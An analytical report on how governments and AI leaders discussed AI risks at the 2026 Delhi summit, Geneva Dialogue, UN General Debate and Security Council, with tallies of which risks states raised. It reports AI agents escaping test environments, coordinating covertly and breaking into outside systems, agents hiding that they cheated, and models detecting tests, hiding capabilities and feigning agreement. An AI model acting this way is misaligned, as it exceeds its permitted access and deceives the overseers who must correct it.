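
### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the next AI summit in New Delhi, the first in the series to take place in the Global South. In the General Debate the previous September, India had said it would use AI for human welfare, with "inclusion and impact" as the summit's watchwords. That month, George told the Security Council that the summit would show how AI could support inclusive and sustainable development, and that nobody should restrict access to technology needed for development. He also warned against the "stigmatization" of new technologies.

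India's main concern was therefore unequal access, as Modi's had been when he co-chaired the Paris summit. George mentioned risks mainly in connection with military AI. The word "Impact" in the summit's title reflected the same emphasis, but the host chose the title, so it is little evidence of the guests' priorities.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue opened on 6 July 2026 with nearly 4,000 participants. Governments and others had sent more than 1,600 written contributions, and the organizers had arranged the discussion in four thematic clusters on AI's opportunities and the challenges of governing it. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, another automatic transcript, covers the opening session.

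The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. López, of El Salvador, said that countries need skills, infrastructure and money to take part, as well as a place in the room. Rein Tammsaar, of Estonia, said they had heard in consultations around the world that people could benefit fully from AI only if it was safe and respected human rights and international law. He hoped for a "San Francisco moment", after the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945, but said the immediate objective was to understand differences better, not to eliminate them.

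Guterres spoke of machines that make choices with less and less human oversight. He said institutions built to govern machines that follow commands "are not ready for machines that decide". This was much closer to a warning about loss of control than his 2024 reference to an "existential threat". He also warned about the concentration of computing power, data and talent in a handful of companies and countries, and about lies as persuasive as the truth.

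He then made four sets of requests. On safety, he wanted common minimum standards and testing methods for frontier systems. He also proposed that companies pledge to test any AI system a child can reach, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to a human. On human rights, he said that machines may inform decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, but people must make them. On capacity, he asked governments to support a global fund and a network of training centers, for which more than 20 countries had already nominated institutions. On transparency, he wanted AI companies to disclose their carbon emissions and their water and land use, and to run every data center on renewable energy by 2030. By then, he said, data centers could use more electricity than all but five countries.

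The co-chairs later saw views converging on subjects including child protection and capacity. Few governments lose anything by agreeing to protect children, but common tests for frontier systems place much heavier demands on the few countries that have such systems, above all the United States.

Guterres raised military AI although the Assembly had excluded it. He said the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield and that international law must ban "killer robots". Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, responded to doubts that the UN should deal with AI by citing the Charter, which commits members to cooperate on economic, social and humanitarian problems. She also asked how many policymakers, apart from a handful of experts, really understood what was happening in AI.

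### The evidence behind the worries

The Panel presented its preliminary report the same morning. The Panel's 40 experts had worked on it for about six weeks and included only what they could all accept. Ressa, who chairs the Panel with Bengio, called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report does not bind any government, but readers can use it to compare what governments fear with what researchers have found.

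On **jobs**, the Panel was more cautious than Sánchez and did not conclude that AI would cause mass unemployment. Some US evidence showed employment falling among young workers in AI-exposed occupations relative to other workers, while Danish evidence showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. According to the Panel, institutions, skills and employers' choices shape the outcome along with the technology.

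The Panel's findings supported governments' complaints about **unequal access**. In one test, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into insecticides, errors that could kill someone relying on it for medical advice. Current AI works well in only a handful of the world's 7,000 or more languages, although at least 1,000 others already have the foundations needed to support it. But the economists on the Panel found that having AI tools does not in itself bring benefits. Firms and countries also need the data, skills and institutions to use them, so a government that obtains the access it asked for in New York may still see little growth.

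On **disinformation**, the Panel found that false claims generated by AI are as persuasive as true ones, and that developers can tune even small models to be highly persuasive. In 2024, people used AI to impersonate public officials in 38 countries. The Panel's specialists argued that removing individual posts would not solve the problem, because the systems that produced them can produce a million more. They wanted governance to cover how the systems are designed, including how algorithms choose what people see. Most governments that had complained about deepfakes had not gone that far. The specialists also admitted that existing studies measure only short-term effects, in a few countries and languages.

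On **misuse**, Ressa told delegates that a frontier model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most secure operating systems. The same ability helps defenders find and repair such flaws and attackers exploit them, and nobody could guarantee which use would prevail. AI agents were also vulnerable, and in some studies attacks on AI systems that write code had succeeded up to 84% of the time.

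On **loss of control**, Bengio said there was still no known technical guarantee that AI would follow instructions, norms or laws. Tests had shown frontier models recognizing that they were being tested, hiding their capabilities and pretending to agree with the tester. This undermines the approach ministers took in Seoul, which relied on measuring whether a model can evade oversight and is inclined to, because a model that behaves well only during the test would pass. The Panel issued sharper warnings about AI agents later in the year.

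The Panel left policy choices to governments, as its mandate requires. Governments are due to continue the discussion at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

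## Autumn 2026: loss of control reaches the Security Council

In Geneva, Bengio had used test results to support his warning about AI that disobeys instructions. By September, governments could point to damage outside the laboratory. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the closed environments where the company was evaluating them. They coordinated through an unauthorized message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models. Hugging Face traced roughly 17,600 separate actions to the agents, spread over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organizations'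 real systems during similar tests.

The July break-in fits the first half of the definition of loss of control, since the agents acted against their makers' intentions. The second half, that people cannot stop the system, fits less well because people did stop the agents after some days. But the break-in gave diplomats a real incident to cite instead of a thought experiment. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed in New York on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed an Australian government health statistics database.

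A few days before the General Debate, Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats". In 2024 he named two such threats, and used "existential" to describe the size of the changes AI might bring. "Runaway" is more specific, so a coder could now reasonably classify his warning as loss of control.

### The 2026 General Debate

Leaders had many concerns besides AI when the debate opened on 22 September. AsiaOne's *World leaders meet at UN as their planet grapples with war* (2026), an Associated Press preview, listed wars in Iran, Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan, Congo and Myanmar, along with blocked shipping routes and rising prices. Presidents Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin and Prime Minister Modi did not attend. Xi was in the United States that week to see President Trump in Washington, but he sent a vice-president to New York.

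China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump called AI "super intelligence" and said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control it. He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He also promised to watch the technology closely and to keep the American lead safely and responsibly, which implies that something could go wrong, but he did not say what. His remarks therefore mention AI without emphasizing any risk. A year earlier he had named a specific danger, biological weapons, and proposed using AI to check that nobody was making them.

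Trump did emphasize his objection to other governments' remedies. Kratsios had made the same objection in the Security Council in 2025, but a president's General Debate speech carries more authority than an adviser's statement. The United States was staying in the UN, however, and had just paid $725 million of its dues, enough to keep its vote in the General Assembly. It can keep opposing common rules from inside the organization, which matters more to anyone negotiating them than its absence would.

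President Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power, language models and AI industry, and to be able to independently examine the systems it uses. He said that countries must learn to audit the models themselves and not "depend on a handful of private actors". In such an audit, someone other than the developer inspects a model and judges whether it is safe to use. An auditor might notice that a model deceives its users, which bears on loss of control, but Macron's stated reason was dependence on a few companies, so concentrated power is the safer category for his statement.

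France also can't easily satisfy this demand alone, because an auditor needs the developer's cooperation and most of the leading developers are American. Macron's wish for home-grown models makes more sense given this constraint, since a government has a better chance of inspecting a model built by a company under its own laws. He conceded that a global race for frontier models was under way and said France meant to take part. He asked for more international cooperation only in fields he considered especially sensitive, including space, defense and cybersecurity.

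Brazil's President Lula saw the race itself as the problem. He said that a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. In 2024 he had complained of an oligopoly of knowledge and proposed a seat for every state as the remedy. This time he asked for regulation of the companies and said that failing to provide it would be "an unforgivable historical omission". His charge that they were bypassing the Panel is a little unfair, because companies have no duty to consult it. His criticism of the race is stronger, because several of the companies' own leaders also call it dangerous.

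President Lee of South Korea emphasized unequal access, saying that AI could drive prosperity and sustainable development but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". He announced a global AI hub in South Korea that would bring together international organizations, development banks, companies and universities to work on climate change, health and food security. A year before, while chairing the Security Council, he had compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour people. His emphasis probably changed because he was now speaking to the whole Assembly, where most members are poorer than South Korea and want a share of the technology, though he may also have become less worried. Another likely reason is that the hub gives South Korea a role of its own.

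None of these four presidents, as China Daily reports them, described AI escaping human control. But they all spoke on the first day, and three of them lead countries with large AI ambitions. More than 120 delegations raised AI, and UN News reported that questions of control, accountability and equitable access were prominent. "Control" might refer to runaway systems, weapons or the companies that own the technology, and Lula's speech would fit the last meaning well. Still, hardly any government in the 2025 debate had raised loss of control in any form that a coder could recognize.

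### France's case for the Council

The next day France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial meeting on frontier AI, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Council had discussed AI at three formal meetings in three years, all under broad titles. This was its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the chance that people lose control of them.

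France had to show that the subject belonged before the Security Council, because Russia had argued in 2025 that AI in general lies outside the Council's mandate. France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical domains, and therefore enables more people to do the kind of harm that threatens peace.

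The Council would find it hard to object to France's argument, since it has treated terrorists' access to weapons of mass destruction as its business for over twenty years. But the argument is about misuse, where a person wants to do harm and a model helps. The new part of the agenda was systems acting against everyone's wishes, and the argument doesn't show that these threaten international peace. France would have needed a different argument for that, and Australia supplied the material for one on the same day: when an agent built in one country enters another government's systems, the victim has to work out whether it is an accident or an attack, and may guess wrong.

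The Council also found AI misuse a difficult subject, although every member opposes terrorists' use of AI. On 11 September, at the meeting on the anniversary of the 9/11 attacks, members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Such statements need the consent of all fifteen members. Global Issues reported that the talks had been tense, partly over references to particular groups and partly over new language on technology.

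Barrot went further than France's legal case. According to Shang and Tan, he said that developers must not build AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and oversight, and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Taken literally, his first demand would require development to slow whenever understanding falls behind, and Bengio thinks understanding has already fallen behind. Barrot did not draw that conclusion, at least in Shang and Tan's account. But his position differs greatly from France's in 2025. At the Paris summit that year, France competed for investment and left the severe risks out of the final text, and in September its representative emphasized disinformation.

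### What the invited speakers wanted

Four people who did not represent any government briefed the Council first. Bengio and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attended in person. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video, as The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) had reported they would.

Bengio gave the harshest account of the summer. He said the agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide that they had cheated, and that "they took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged a common suspicion that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, since a dangerous product is also an impressive one. He replied that the behavior is well documented and that independent experts have confirmed it. His reply answers doubts about the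 facts but leaves open whether companies stress certain dangers because the resulting rules would suit them. That is a fair question to ask of the three speakers who came after him.

Bengio also attacked the excuse that companies can't slow down because their rivals won't. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, but a product of the companies' choices. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." One company can slow down, but whether that makes the world safer depends on what its competitors do, which is why the companies say they want governments to bind everyone at once. Bengio's point is weaker against companies that make this argument than against those that cite the race without acknowledging their own part in it.

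Bengio asked the Council to take catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control seriously. He also called for a licensing requirement for developers of frontier AI. The Scientific Panel is not allowed to recommend policies, so this call is best read as his own.

Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that people can align, monitor and keep them safe. Two months earlier, his company's agents had broken out during an evaluation, and evaluations are supposed to provide some of that evidence. The standard changes little if companies judge the evidence themselves. Altman seemed to accept this, at least in principle, when he said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments had to shape them, according to BNN Bloomberg.

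Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He warned of misuse, above all for biological weapons, and of a loss of control if capabilities accelerate beyond what developers can handle. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists his three proposals for cooperation, ordered from easy to hard. He proposed that countries begin with narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for ways to evaluate frontier systems and verify that other countries are keeping their promises, and for common standards for testing models.

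The ban would probably win the most support and change the least, since the Biological Weapons Convention already outlaws the weapons themselves. The verification in Amodei's second proposal would make a difference, because the convention still has no inspectors, but it is much harder to achieve. Inspectors can count warheads, but to verify a promise about a model they may need access to software that its owner regards as a commercial and military secret.

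Delangue disagreed with the others about what to fear. His company had been the victim in July, but he warned against fear-based stories about AI and said that science-fiction imagery and descriptions of machines as people should not drive decisions. He argued that the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers outmatch defenders and a few companies or countries hold capabilities that others lack. With this concern about **concentrated power**, he came closest of the four to what governments from Africa and Latin America had been saying for years.

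As a remedy, Delangue wanted companies to share full step-by-step records of what their agents did, so that outsiders could study how an attack unfolded. He also wanted wider use of open-source AI. That conflicts with Amodei's concern about biological weapons, because a company cannot take back a model that a terrorist has already downloaded. Delangue would reply that defenders need strong tools too. Each side's argument fits its commercial interests: Hugging Face's business depends on open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly from closed ones.

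The table sets the briefers' proposals beside the nearest thing that a permanent member of the Council said that day.

| Proposal | Invited speakers who made it | Nearest position of a permanent member |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reporting of AI incidents | Bengio, Altman and Amodei; Delangue wanted disclosure of agents' traces | China: emergency response and cooperation across borders; Britain: better protection against AI accidents |
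| Common standards for testing frontier models | Altman, Amodei | France: rules that states write together at the UN |
| Verification of states' commitments | Amodei | France: stronger oversight, without details |
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | China: action against misuse by terrorists and criminals |
| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio | None |
| Wider use of open-source AI | Delangue | China: openness and open source |

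Incident reporting has the widest support of these ideas and is one of the easiest to accept, because a government can report an accident without agreeing to any limit on what its companies build. Bengio asked for a common definition first. An agent breaking into another company is clearly an incident. It is less clear whether an incident has occurred when an agent tries and fails to leave its test environment, or reaches a stranger's system and does nothing there. Without a common definition, each company would decide for itself what counts, and the most careful companies would look the most dangerous because they would report the most.

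### The governments' replies

Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. He accepted international dialogue, which he had barely mentioned in 2025, but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Around the same time, the United States reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, while rejecting a process that would give all 193 UN members, or the fifteen on the Security Council, a say over American companies.

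Council speakers had mentioned a pause button before. In 2023 China's ambassador wanted people always to be able to press it, meaning that they could stop a system that is going wrong. Kratsios was talking about stopping research. A government could easily want the first and refuse the second. It is a pity that speakers use the same image for both, because a working off switch is one of the few things that supporters of fast development and supporters of caution should both want.

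China's current ambassador, Fu Cong, addressed a wider range of risks. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against the "endogenous and derivative" risks of AI. Roughly, endogenous risks arise inside the technology and derivative risks arise when people use it. Endogenous risks may well include loss of control, but Fu did not say so. He did specifically mention terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. On military AI, he warned against strategic miscalculation, an arms race and indiscriminate attacks, and insisted that humans keep the final decision.

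He spoke most forcefully about unequal access. He said AI is the common wealth of humanity and must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He defended every country's right to choose its own AI products and condemned exclusive "small circles" that force others to pick a side. Much of this repeated what his colleagues had told the Council since 2023, but he added a security argument. He said rival blocs with separate technical standards will produce systems that don't work together, which creates a hidden danger for everyone.

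Fu's argument is partly right. Countries that test models in incompatible ways can't compare results, and an alert about a dangerous agent is of little use to a government that can't read it. But Fu used the argument against export restrictions, and it supports common safety standards, which two countries could share while still refusing to sell each other chips.

Fu also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which he called the first intergovernmental organization devoted to AI. China had only proposed it when its vice minister addressed the Council in 2025, but it now existed in Shanghai. Fu insisted that the UN remain the main channel for governing AI. That position is compatible with expanding the Shanghai body if the body sticks to training and development, but the two would be harder to reconcile if it began to write rules.

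The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarized the meeting as the United States rejecting international controls and China calling for shared governance. This is accurate but incomplete, because by governance Fu mainly meant a fairer distribution of AI and a larger voice for developing countries. He did not propose that anyone outside China should inspect Chinese models, so his speech did not amount to support for Amodei's verification plan.

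Russia's deputy ambassador said that any dialogue must rest on consensus, include everyone and take place between governments. Each condition has a respectable purpose, but together they would give every state a veto. Limiting the dialogue to governments would also leave little room for the companies that know most about AI systems. The leaders of three of those companies had just addressed the Council.

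Britain's foreign secretary, Miliband, said that governments must make sure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must get better at preventing AI accidents. He argued that people could gain the technology's enormous benefits only with regulation in place. In 2025 David Lammy had told the Council that superintelligence would act "on our behalf", and had worried about malign actors. Miliband's concern with accidents, which can happen without malign actors, brought Britain back toward Dowden's 2023 reference to "misadventure", although Miliband did not say that people might lose control altogether.

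At the meeting on loss of control, the clearest warnings came from a scientist and two company heads. Of the five permanent members, France came closest to adopting the warning, Britain spoke of accidents, China and Russia spoke of human control in ambiguous terms, and the United States worried about the remedy. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported Fu's remarks at far greater length than those of the other ministers, so the shorter accounts are not evidence that the others said less.

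### November

The Council returned to technology on 24 November in an open debate on resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change. Fu said that AI and unmanned systems could be powerful tools for keeping the peace but could also drive **military escalation**. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he repeated his objections to technological barriers and to stretching the idea of national security, and that he opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their affairs. The last objection could cover a cyberattack, a drone strike or a foreign chatbot that discusses local politics.

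Guterres made much more detailed requests. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and a multilateral framework for managing them under independent oversight. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said people trust because governments held the makers to account. The comparison works well for accountability, but regulators in those fields had time to learn from crashes, poisonings and reactor accidents, whereas Amodei and Bengio fear a first AI disaster too large to learn from.

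On war, Guterres said that today's conflicts had become testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and that connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons was "a recipe for catastrophe". He warned that armies might blame an algorithm for a killing that a commander should answer for. He also linked disinformation to diplomacy, saying, "Parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace." He again urged states to open negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which he had wanted them to finish by the end of 2026. He was speaking five weeks before that deadline, which is also when his term ends.

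Britain made the strongest statement on loss of control of any government that autumn. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior members of parliament, that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He read aloud parts of a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body. A transcript is in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), published by the member of parliament who had asked Burnham about companies that use AI to improve AI.

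The institute wrote that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. It said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process will go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In 2025, Guatemala had asked the Council to consider that last stage, recursive self-improvement, as a red line. Burnham was less guarded, saying the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", after which AI could improve itself in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling.

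The politician's version is more alarming than the experts', but not unreasonable as policy. If nobody knows whether a threshold is near, and crossing it may be irreversible, a government has good reason to act before the uncertainty clears. The harder question is what to do, and here *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
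- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Developers can comply with the second and third now, and a government can check whether they have. Both are close to what Altman and Amodei had asked for in September, and to the audits Macron wanted. The first is instead the result that everyone wants, and no developer yet knows how to guarantee it. If a treaty simply required it, compliance would be either impossible or easy to claim. The list also leaves out unequal access, the concern that most developing countries put first, although Burnham did offer the institute's expertise to other countries.

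Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The choice of forum is risky because Britain can't choose who takes part, as it did at Bletchley. The G20's members include the United States, China, Russia, India and Brazil. An agreement there would cover nearly every country with a frontier developer, but it would need the consent of a president who had told the General Assembly ten weeks earlier that he would encourage AI and not rein it in.

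A recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions, may explain some of the urgency. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not finished their work. He ordered a review of every department's defenses and promised a law requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Council's guests had wanted a similar reporting rule for AI developers, but the promised law so far covers the likely victims of attacks. If Burnham was right, the attack was a case of people misusing AI, not evidence of AI slipping out of control. He spoke about the attack and loss of control on the same afternoon, and the public release puts them under a single headline about humans remaining in control.

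## Which risks come up most, and in whose speeches

Closing the 2026 General Debate on 28 September, General Assembly president Khalilur Rahman said that 128 delegations had talked about AI, compared with five four years earlier, and that more had raised it than had raised climate change or human rights. Xinhua's *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* (尚, 2026) and Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) both reported the figures. They show that AI has become an ordinary subject for a speech, but Rahman gave no numbers for the specific risks that speakers raised.

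### How many speeches mention AI

DiploFoundation, the organization that runs Digital Watch, published figures of its own for 2023 and 2025.

| Debate | Figure | Who counted | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | Rahman, looking back in 2026 | Delegations that raised AI |
| 2023 | 39 | Digital Watch | Speeches that featured AI |
| 2025 | 297 of 1,281 | Digital Watch | Arguments about AI or any other digital issue |
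| 2026 | 128 of 194 | Rahman | Delegations that raised AI |

These figures are not comparable enough to show a trend. The 2025 figure is a count of arguments, and a single speech can contain several. It also covers cybersecurity, internet access and online platforms, which governments discussed long before they discussed AI. Neither report of Rahman's speech explains how he counted, so it is unclear whether he included speakers who mentioned AI only once in passing, or those who condemned autonomous weapons without using the words "artificial intelligence".

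The low figure for 2022 is fairly reliable, because Digital Watch's daily reports on that year's debate also link five countries to AI. The denominator for 2026 is a little less certain, though the share is about two thirds either way. As in 2026, 194 speakers addressed the hall in 2025, and Global Issues' *‘Hot debates about hot topics’, a strength not a weakness* (2025) breaks that total down into 189 member states, three observers (Palestine, the Holy See and the European Union), the Secretary-General and the Assembly's president. If the 2026 total had the same make-up, between 65% and 68% of the member states that spoke mentioned AI.

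The series has no comparable number for the 2024 debate because Digital Watch's daily reports for that year discuss AI together with every other digital subject. The nearest substitute is the December 2024 Security Council meeting, where all fifteen members spoke about AI because it was the topic.

The years 2023 and 2025 can be compared more consistently because Digital Watch names the countries behind each of its points. Its 2023 highlights link 38 member states to AI, close to its own total of 39 speeches. Its 2025 survey and daily reports link about 70. The number nearly doubled in two years, well before the dramatic incident in the summer of 2026.

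Most of these mentions were short. Digital Watch calculated that digital subjects of every kind made up 2.51% of the words in all the 2023 speeches. That year, the year after ChatGPT's release, AI came up in 39 speeches, while 44 covered digital development, such as connecting people to the internet and digitizing public services.

### The six risks in 2023 and 2025

The tally below uses the same lists to count how many governments raised each risk. A member state appears in a risk's row if Digital Watch attributes to it a point that names the risk and connects it with AI, algorithms, deepfakes or autonomous weapons. A state can appear in several rows but only once in each. A request for fairer access counts as a worry about unequal access, but an account of a government's own AI projects or an offer to help others does not. The tally excludes vague phrases such as "challenges for international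 security". It also excludes the EU, the Holy See and UN officials because they are not member states. Because Digital Watch paraphrases the speeches, the tally records mentions and cannot measure emphasis.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access and concentrated power | **7:** Germany, Indonesia, Morocco, Nicaragua, Singapore, South Korea, Venezuela | **22:** Bangladesh, Barbados, Cameroon, China, Congo, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Greece, Grenada, Guyana, Kazakhstan, Malawi, Mauritania, Mozambique, Nigeria, Philippines, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Timor-Leste, Türkiye, Uzbekistan |
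| Military escalation | **9:** Antigua and Barbuda, Costa Rica, Germany, Israel, Monaco, New Zealand, Philippines, Singapore, Ukraine | **6:** Costa Rica, Micronesia, Mozambique, San Marino, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine |
| Misuse | **5:** Israel, Monaco, Nepal, Philippines, United Kingdom | **6:** Costa Rica, Croatia, Cyprus, Latvia, Philippines, United Kingdom |
| Disinformation | **4:** Iceland, Israel, Qatar, United Kingdom | **7:** Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Greece, Iceland, Latvia, Mozambique, United Kingdom |
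| Labor disruption | **2:** Argentina, Israel | **2:** Greece, Mozambique |
| Loss of control | **2:** Israel, United Kingdom | **0** |

Concern about unequal access grew far more than concern about any other risk. The number of states that mentioned AI rose by a factor of about 1.8, while the number that complained about access or power tripled. Mentions of disinformation grew at roughly the same rate as mentions of AI, and mentions of misuse hardly grew. Mentions of military escalation, the most common worry in 2023, fell.

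Some of these entries are judgment calls. Mozambique's warning of "social manipulation" and Netanyahu's of "manipulation of minds" are in the disinformation row because it was the closest match. The military row for 2025 leaves out Croatia and Latvia, which expressed concern about drones "with or without AI". Adding them would raise it to eight. In 2023, Digital Watch listed Malta and St. Vincent and the Grenadines under existential threats, but the last row leaves them out because Malta raised the fear to dismiss it and St. Vincent did not describe how AI would become a threat. About five of the 22 governments in the first row for 2025, including Egypt and Timor-Leste, only asked for access and did not warn of what would happen without it. Without them, the row would still be more than twice as long as in 2023.

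A single speech can also change the small counts. Netanyahu's six minutes on AI put Israel in five of the six rows for 2023. Without that speech, labor and loss of control would each have had one country. In 2025, according to Digital Watch, his only point about AI was that Arab and Muslim states that cooperated with Israel would gain its technology, so Israel does not appear in the table for that year.

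### What drops out of the lists

The software behind Digital Watch's 2025 survey makes errors that a reader can catch by comparing the survey with the daily reports. The survey attributes the same paragraph about AI's benefits to Costa Rica, Latvia and Spain. Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital on Day 2 of UNGA80* divides that paragraph among them: Spain spoke of a fair digital transformation, Costa Rica of medical research and access to knowledge, and Latvia of growth and healthcare. The survey also lists Côte d'Ivoire twice under two spellings, each time with a call for binding standards. It attributes remarks about sexual deepfakes to the Secretary-General, while the daily report for the last day correctly attributes them to Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president.

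The tally leaves out one sentence because its contents cannot be divided among the states it covers. The sentence describes Greece, Barbados, Mauritius and Zimbabwe as hoping that the new UN bodies would prevent deeper inequality and "the distortion of facts". Including it would add two states to unequal access, making 24, and three to disinformation, making ten, but the leading category would stay the same.

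A more serious problem is that paraphrase can remove the words a coder is looking for. Italy is missing from the labor row for 2023, although Meloni devoted one of that year's gloomiest passages to machines that would make people unnecessary. Digital Watch instead recorded her call for ethical limits on algorithms. China is missing from the 2023 highlights on AI, although its vice-president had spoken about AI rules.

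Disinformation is the most undercounted risk in the table. In 2025, at least fourteen other states, including Brazil, Ghana, Lithuania, Moldova, Pakistan and Serbia, complained about false information, but Digital Watch's wording doesn't mention AI. Some of them were surely thinking partly of AI and others of ordinary propaganda, so the category's true rank is unclear. If all fourteen counted, disinformation would be almost level with unequal access.

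The *UNGA Disarmament Index 2025* (2025) provides a small independent check on the military row. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, compiles the index. It quotes every passage of the General Debate that concerns war, weapons or militarism, sorted under labels such as "nuclear weapons" and "artificial intelligence". In the entries for Albania, Algeria, Haiti, the Holy See and Honduras, no speaker connected AI with weapons or war. None of the five is in the military row, so the two sources agree on this point for these speakers.

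Albania, Haiti and the Holy See all mentioned AI, but Digital Watch's AI highlights connect only Haiti with the subject. President Bajram Begaj of Albania listed AI among the world's connected challenges, next to terrorism and climate change, and said that human intelligence and compassion would have to solve the problems of the time. Digital Watch included his remarks on ethical standards in the digital age but left out his reference to AI. Five entries are too few to correct the 2025 total of about 70 states, but if the software routinely overlooks speeches like Begaj's, part of the rise to 128 delegations in 2026 comes from a change in who was counting.

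The index's editors give the label "artificial intelligence" to both Begaj's passage and one by Haiti's leader that asks only for AI to serve peace, development and human dignity, so anyone who counted the labels would classify both as concern about military AI.

Ahmed Attaf, Algeria's foreign minister, asked the Security Council for rules on military AI on 24 September 2025, but he did not mention AI in the General Debate five days later. He spoke of technological revolutions taking place while the gap between North and South widened, then turned to Palestine, Western Sahara, Libya and a quarrel with Mali. The Council's debate that week probably reduced mentions of military AI in the Assembly, since governments that had just made their case in the Council had less reason to use their fifteen minutes on it. That would explain at least part of the fall from nine states to six. Governments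 are unlikely to have become less worried about AI in war, given how many joined the Council's debate.

### Access, under an old name and a new one

Part of the growth in the first row comes from countries making largely the same complaint but now using AI as the most obvious example. In 2023 Sri Lanka complained of widening divides between North and South, and Timor-Leste described digital technology as a new source of inequality, but neither complaint was about AI in particular. By 2025 Sri Lanka wanted to close the gap between states that can and cannot benefit from AI, and Timor-Leste wanted investment in the AI capabilities of the poorest countries.

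Unusually, Mauritania made the connection from the start. It was one of the five countries that raised AI in 2022, when it warned of a gap "widening day by day", and it repeated the warning almost unchanged in 2025.

Most of the 22 governments wanted access to AI and did not object to who controls it. The clearest complaints about power came from Greece, Barbados and Cuba. Greece feared the power of a few multinational corporations, and Barbados complained that a commercial AI system had withheld the country's history. According to Digital Watch, Cuba's foreign minister spoke of a "dictatorship of the algorithm" imposed by a few companies that decide what people see, read and hear. Türkiye asked for training and also warned against domination.

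African governments were blunter in the Council that week than in the Assembly. Kenya's minister complained to the Council about dependence on foreign systems, but in the General Debate Kenya said only that technology was outpacing governance. Sierra Leone had linked AI to slavery and colonial conquest in the Council, but its General Debate speech, as Digital Watch Observatory recorded it, asked rich countries to honor their promises on technology transfer. The Council's meeting was devoted to AI, so a minister had time to explain the history behind the request. The General Debate speeches alone would suggest that Africa mainly wants equipment and training.

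### Who worries about what

The **United States** does not appear in the table in either year. In 2023 Biden asked companies to make AI safe before releasing it but named no particular harm. In 2024 he listed deepfakes, novel pathogens and bioweapons, but the table doesn't cover that debate. In 2025 Trump presented AI as a way to police the ban on biological weapons, and in 2026 he objected to international control of AI and named no dangers. The shift from listing risks to listing none came with the new administration in January 2025.

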